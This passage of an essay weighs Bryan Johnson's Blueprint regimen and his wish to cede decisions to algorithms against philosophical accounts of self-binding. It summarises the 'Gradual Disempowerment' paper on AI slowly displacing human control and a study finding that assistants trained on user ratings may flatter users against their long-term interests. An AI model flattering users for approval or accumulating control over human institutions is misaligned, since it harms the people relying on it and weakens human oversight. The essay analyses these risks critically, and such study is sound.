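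It is also possible that he has retreated. In 2023 he said, in the present tense, that algorithms "understand and can guide me better than I can guide myself", and that Blueprint had demonstrated this. By October 2026 his confidence had fallen, even though AI had become far more capable. He also told Mills that no human knows enough to judge whether the world is headed for "utopia, dystopia or extinction", which is far less certain than calling the mesh inevitable.

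Most likely, he still expects the handover but no longer thinks it has begun with him. This makes him more consistent but greatly weakens his argument. If the algorithm was always a group of doctors using laboratory results, Blueprint never tested handing control to AI. He also said no when the question of handing control to AI came up for his own health.

Johnson still has little confidence in human government. Mills asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI executives, some of whom are in group chats with him, deciding the fate of the world. Johnson asked in return whether anyone could be comfortable "at any point in time with humans running the show". He said people "wing it" and act at the last moment, but are resilient and might succeed this time.

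Mills had asked about a few particular executives, but Johnson answered about the whole species. People have winged it for a long time and are still here, partly because no single group was in charge of everything, so others could correct each group's mistakes. Giving AI companies or their systems control over everybody would remove that protection.

### How far the comparison holds

Blueprint differs from the future Johnson describes in who chose the goal, who writes the rules, how errors become apparent, and whether anyone can take back control.

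Johnson chose his own goal and bears most of the consequences, but no single person chooses humanity's goals. When the Bankless hosts worried that people who lived for centuries would pile up wealth and power, he called this a "societal engineering problem" that was "very easy" compared with other problems, and suggested term limits and a periodic wealth tax. One host objected that these are the hardest problems because they require getting people to cooperate. The host was right, and Johnson's regimen didn't face this difficulty because it never had to deal with anyone who wanted him to fail.

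Johnson can question and dismiss the people who make Blueprint's rules. He can ask a doctor why he should take a pill, and the doctor can answer in terms he understands. In the mesh, systems would reconcile goals faster than people can think and without their awareness, so nobody could examine each rule before it took effect. People would have to judge the systems by their results, and somebody would have to decide which results are better. Johnson's condition that an algorithm must prove itself superior leaves that decision to the human minds he wants to demote.

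Errors in Blueprint affect one volunteer, Johnson. A bad peptide ruined a night's sleep for him. The problem with rapamycin took years to discover, but billions of people were not taking the drug, and doctors knew what a normal resting heart rate was. A worldwide system that slowly made people lonelier or less capable might affect everyone at once, leaving no untouched population for comparison. If the same system also ran the measurements, the damage could be hidden even if no one intended it.

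Finally, Johnson could dismiss his team and quit Blueprint today, and he would still have his house, money and legal rights. TIME reported that Kate Tolo, the first person after Johnson to commit to Blueprint, asked for a 30-day trial first. A society that came to depend on AI to run its economy, courts and army might have no way to hold such a trial, because by the end of it the people who used to do those jobs would have lost the skills or the authority to take them back.

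In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without any AI system plotting against people or anyone voting for it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually came to do this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't, so each replacement would make sense to whoever made it. A government that got most of its revenue from AI firms would have less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens with less economic power would have fewer ways to make it listen.

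The paper's argument is about incentives and can't show how likely any of this is. Governments could slow the process by law, for instance by reserving some decisions for people. But the gradual process it describes is a more plausible route to Johnson's future than humanity deciding all at once to give up control, as he did one evening. Johnson should recognize this gradual loss of control from his own overeating.

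### "We already do this"

Johnson's best reply is that ceding decisions to algorithms is already ordinary. When Stebbings asked whether humans have permission to give themselves over to algorithms, he answered, "We already do this." The Lamp's *Less Than Angels* likens his idea to Google Maps, but with directions for the body. Most drivers, perhaps including some who find Johnson's ideas dystopian, follow Google Maps without feeling that they have surrendered anything. The software has traffic data that they lack, so a driver who relied on his own judgment at every junction would mostly arrive late.

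Johnson is right that deferring to a better system can be sensible, and that people will do it without changing their philosophy. But a driver using navigation software chooses the destination, can see whether he has arrived, and can ignore a dangerous turn. Navigation software therefore does well on most of the points where the mesh does badly, and it would be more like the mesh if it also chose the destination.

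Some of the algorithms people already obey come closer to that. A social media feed picks what a person sees next, and its owner profits when the person keeps looking. Johnson counts social media, streaming and gambling among the addictions he called "perfectly engineered to keep us in their grip" in a post read out on Bankless. He thinks people are worse off for deferring to these systems.

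## Does a person who obeys an algorithm lose control of his life or gain it?

There is an old argument that a man who gives up choices in advance, as Johnson has, can have more control over his life than one who does whatever he feels like at 7 p.m. Johnson himself makes the arrangement sound like a surrender. On 20VC in 2024 he said he was saying yes to the algorithm but "explicitly saying no to myself". At his Don't Die summit in Los Angeles in January 2025, according to The Lamp, he recalled an agreement he had made four years earlier: "I agree to do everything the algorithm says."

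### Tied to the mast

The social theorist Jon Elster made a story from Homer's *Odyssey* the standard illustration of self-binding, which means limiting one's own later choices in advance to avoid giving in to a temptation one foresees. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The enchantress Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him up. He does, and when he hears the Sirens and demands to be let go, the crew ignore him. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with Circe's warning. At the mast Ulysses can move less than any of his crew, but he gets what he wanted, which was to hear the song and live. The crew are following his earlier orders, so they haven't taken over his life.

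The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how this differs from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who knows he will want to watch a movie tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes a man who knows the same thing about himself but asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Both men predict their evening wishes correctly, but the second plans to frustrate his. Johnson, who knew Evening Bryan would appear every day, was in the second man's position.

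The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to say which of these wishes is really the person's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. The essay *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes he didn't. Frankfurt cares most about whether a person wants a given desire to be the one that moves him to act. Someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him is a "wanton", as Sider summarizes it in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person with free will can have the will he wants to have.

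By this standard Johnson was free to eat the brownies, since nobody stopped him, but his will was not free, because he acted on a craving he didn't want to act on. Firing Evening Bryan was an attempt to get the will he wanted. His description of hunger on 20VC fits Frankfurt's account well. He treats hunger as "an idea that is introduced to me" and watches how he responds. When he says no "to himself", he is rejecting a desire he has disowned.

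Ulysses still wanted to go to the Sirens when he was tied to the mast, so by Frankfurt's standard the crew saved his life without freeing his will. *Ulysses' will* (2012), a paper on external constraints, counts them as genuine self-control but not as willpower. Adam Smith wrote at length about self-command, but according to *Rules within or without*, the commitments that interested him all seem to have been internal. Johnson uses both internal and external constraints. He calls his lapses "infractions", which is how someone talks about a rule he has taken to heart, but when he went to India for six days, he packed an extra suitcase with all the food he would eat there, The Lamp reported. He clearly controls what he eats, which is enough for most practical purposes, but it is harder to tell whether he controls what he wants.

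A more serious problem for Frankfurt's account is that people can get their second-order desires from others. Johnson told 20VC that in his religious years he was always seeking his community's approval. He presumably wanted to be moved by the desires his church approved of, and he later decided that the church was wrong about reality. Wholeheartedly endorsing a rule therefore doesn't show that a person would have chosen it on his own, whether he is a young Mormon or a new Blueprint customer.

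### One vote among thousands

Johnson's own theory of self-government is more radical than Frankfurt's. It starts from his example of the alarm clock, where the self at 6 a.m. presses snooze and overrules the self who set the alarm. On 20VC he asked Stebbings to imagine instead that the present self is "one vote among thousands of future yous", in a sort of democracy within one person.

Letting future selves outvote the present one sounds reasonable for the snooze button, since one self gets ten more minutes in bed and several later ones have to rush. But the voting would restrict much more than oversleeping. If a man of 46 expects to live to 90, and each day counts as one self, about 16,000 future selves can outvote him today. Most of them have a reason to vote against tonight's party, because it will harm their health and they will enjoy very little of it. Tomorrow's self will face nearly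 the same majority, so none of them ever goes to a party, even though each gets a say in whether the others do. Real democracies protect minorities from majorities like this. A person's present vote counts for less the longer he expects to live, and for almost nothing if he plans never to die.

Some future selves might vote for the party, because people also regret what they missed. But none of them exists yet, so somebody has to vote on their behalf. Johnson offers to act as his son's future self, so that the son can ask a man of 46 how to think about decisions in college. The advice may be excellent, but it is Johnson's, and the son may think differently at 46. In Blueprint, test results and doctors stand in for Johnson's own future selves. The doctors can use the tests to estimate the state of his arteries at 70, but they can't tell whether he will wish he had gone to more weddings. Johnson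 said in the same interview, about the future of the species, "We don't know what we're going to care about." If that is true of individuals too, nobody can know how the future selves would vote, and today's planner is attributing his own opinion to all 16,000 of them.

Elster, as Schelling reports, treated the planning self as the authentic one because usually only one of the two selves thinks ahead. The planner arranges things to limit the other self's options, while the other, when in charge, cares only about the present episode. Johnson made plans about Evening Bryan, the man at the refrigerator, who never made any about him.

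Schelling was less sure. "Both selves can be authentic," he wrote of a patient who begs to die at night and is glad to be alive at midday. He also noticed that he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so the self who might prefer bed "goes unrepresented". Evening Bryan is unrepresented in the same way, because the other Bryan always gives the interviews. Planning ahead makes a self more likely to get its way, but that self isn't necessarily right, and sometimes it is the one that needs help. Schelling mentions anorexia, in which a person can restrain herself with great determination while she starves.

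With the brownies, the planner has the better claim, because the relief was brief and Johnson's regret lasted for years. TIME also lists drinking beer with friends and eating ice cream after dinner among the things Johnson's "rascal mind" wants. But someone who goes out for a beer and is still glad of it a week later has no inner conflict to settle. Johnson's own method of judging how he has felt over a week or a month would often favor the beer.

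### A life without wanting

Charlotte Alter, who spent three days with Johnson for TIME in August 2023, doubted that wanting things was a fault. Johnson admires what he calls "the emergent self", which is driven more by computation and less by human want. Alter asked, "what is life without wanting?" She wanted cocktails with a friend, and eggs and bacon for breakfast. She also wanted to take the first plane home so that she would be there when her small daughter woke up, even if the plane landed at 1 a.m. and left her with four hours' sleep.

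Earlier in the visit she had asked Johnson whether there was more to being human than brains and meat. He answered that falling in love, having sex and going to a baseball game are all "biochemical states in the body". That may be true, but it doesn't help his case, because a long life is also a series of biochemical states, and so is his wish to have one. If a chemical description makes a feeling unimportant, it makes that wish unimportant too. "I really don't want to die," he told 20VC. He still wants things, but he ranks this desire above his others.

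Frankfurt's distinction supported Johnson in the case of the brownies, but here it supports Alter. She wants to fly home to her daughter, and she is glad that this desire moves her. A strict rule about sleep would keep her from acting on a desire that is as much her own as any she has.

Emmett Short, the host of Lifespan News, a video program about longevity, has a related complaint. "I think people want technology to adapt to them," he says, whereas Johnson has people adapt to the technology. If your favorite ice cream is chocolate and the algorithm recommends vanilla as healthier, you try to make a healthier chocolate rather than decide that vanilla is now your favorite.

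Johnson partly agrees. When Fridman defended moments of reckless passion on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Johnson replied that the feeling "should just be engineerable", so that he could have it without sacrificing his long-term health. Meanwhile, his tastes have moved toward the regimen. Asked whether his blended meals tasted good, he said, "I love it so much I dream about it." Learning to like a diet is not a loss of control if you set out to do it, and it must make the diet much easier to follow. But people whose tastes adapt to whatever a system gives them will be content with almost any system, so their contentment is weak evidence that the system is good.

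### "Deciding to no longer decide again"

Kate Tolo, who adopted Blueprint after Johnson, began with a 30-day trial. She followed his exact diet and a rigorous sleep routine, took more than 60 pills a day, and did 13 minutes of intense and 39 minutes of moderate exercise daily. She took her own food to brunch and felt "a bit of sadness" when everyone else praised the breakfast burrito. She concluded that the health benefits outweighed the drawbacks and committed for good, which she described to TIME as "deciding to no longer decide again."

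The decision was her own when she made it, because she had tried the life first and knew what she was giving up. She also worked for Johnson, though, which makes it harder to know how free she felt to say no. Whether the decision remains her own depends on whether she can still reverse it. Schelling thought that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, and he regretted that the law did so little to help people do this. An American who checks into a "fat farm" to lose weight can't legally authorize the managers to keep him there once he asks to leave. But Schelling also saw why people might need a way out. A man who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever he smokes may learn that he is terminally ill and has little reason left to quit.

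Only her own resolve kept Tolo on Blueprint, so in practice she could quit whenever she liked. The problem is the ideal of never deciding again, which would let Tolo on one day in 2023 decide for herself on thousands of later days, even though Johnson's democracy was supposed to represent her future selves too. Blueprint has also changed since then. Johnson has given up rapamycin and most of his pills, so anyone who committed to Blueprint permanently in 2023 was agreeing to future versions they hadn't seen.

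### Too much optimization

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman objected that a person can follow good rules too strictly. He said some of the best weeks of his life had involved sleeping under his desk. He was afraid of becoming like an overprotective parent who won't let a child play outside because of a 3 percent chance of death, and he found that breaking strict rules caused him stress.

Johnson answered that the brain is the one organ nobody will be able to replace, and that nobody knows what a four-day work marathon does to it. He added that he and Fridman had chosen different games, and that his was to care more about what people in the year 2500 would think of him than about what people think today. He said he was willing to deprive himself of "all momentary joy" for that, because the pursuit itself made him happy.

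This is a good answer for Johnson, and a monk might say much the same, but it gives Fridman no reason to join him. Fridman weakened his own case by admitting that he had eaten too much brisket the night before, drunk far too much diet soda and slept badly. He also suggested a compromise: fix diet and sleep, and leave the chaos for ideas. This may be the most attractive version of Blueprint, and it fits Johnson's hope of freeing his attention for larger things. But the compromise stops working once the rules about sleep start to determine which friends one can see.

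J. Paul Neeley, the designer who took part in Blueprint's study, knew more than Fridman about trying to be perfect. In *When I'm 125?*, Neeley (2025) describes growing up Mormon, as Johnson did, in a community that believed people could one day become perfect. As a student he played the cello eight hours a day. He felt "like there were two of me", one whom everybody loved and another who was disappointed in himself. When he left the church, he felt like one complete person.

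Johnson left the same church and afterward divided himself into more selves. He says this has worked, and told 20VC that his emotions were much more stable and that he had never been a better human. But Neeley's story suggests that the self who keeps falling short may be suffering from the standard as well as from weakness. Johnson's tally of infractions suggests that, at least in 2023, one of his selves was still falling short.

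### Rules and advisers

Ulysses knew exactly what he had told his crew to do. Johnson's rule about his last meal of the day is similar. He tested the mealtimes himself, he can explain why eating late spoils his sleep, and he knows in the morning what the rule will require at 7 p.m. Promising to do "everything the algorithm says" is more like letting the crew choose the course, because he can't know what the algorithm will require next year.

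Yet Ulysses also depended on an adviser, Circe. He couldn't safely check what she told him about the Sirens, because they had killed those who heard them. People rely on doctors and pilots in the same way, and they would be foolish not to. But Circe advised him about particular dangers and let him decide whether to hear the song, and his crew untied him once the ship was past the island. A person who trusts an adviser loses little control if he keeps his own aims and can stop taking the advice.

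AI assistants can give advice on almost anything, for as long as a person keeps asking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people defer to them, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand over their moral judgments, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. In a check, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

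Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact words of a romantic message, accepted them and came back for the next instruction. A few depended on Claude so heavily that they asked whether to shower or eat first.

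Sharma and colleagues also looked for people who had already acted against their own values. They found signs of this in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270. Typically, the users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. The risk ratings are weaker evidence, because they show that a user might have been led astray, and the researchers usually couldn't see what that user valued. The researchers also don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

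Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, though people may also like to defer. If the conflict is real, a company that trains its assistant on such ratings will get one that pleases users in the moment, including Evening Bryan. Ulysses's crew were useful because they ignored his order to untie him, which an assistant eager for his approval would have obeyed. Blueprint's rules about food don't have this weakness, because Johnson agreed to them in advance and they stay the same however he feels in the evening.

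Other people can help enforce such rules. The Lamp reported that Johnson asked attendees at the summit to enter their health data into his Don't Die app, where they could win points and status. He joked that anyone who slept only four hours and twelve minutes would get a call from him. "You're accountable to the community," he said. Schelling was impressed by how well friends can hold one another to a diet, but he worried that once people could make binding promises about their own behavior, employers, judges and spouses would start to demand them. The attendees still kept some independence. The Lamp's reporter and his partner repeated their fitness tests until they got flattering numbers, and they measured their own waists rather than each other's.

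Johnson told Stebbings on 20VC that he doesn't impose Blueprint on his family. He teaches by example and offers his opinion, but what his children do is their choice "on a moment to moment basis". He took that kind of choice away from himself, but he is right to leave it with them. Elster points out in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses restrained his crew as well as himself, since he blocked their ears. The case for self-binding applies to Johnson because he chose to be bound, but not to his children or anyone else who hasn't made that choice.
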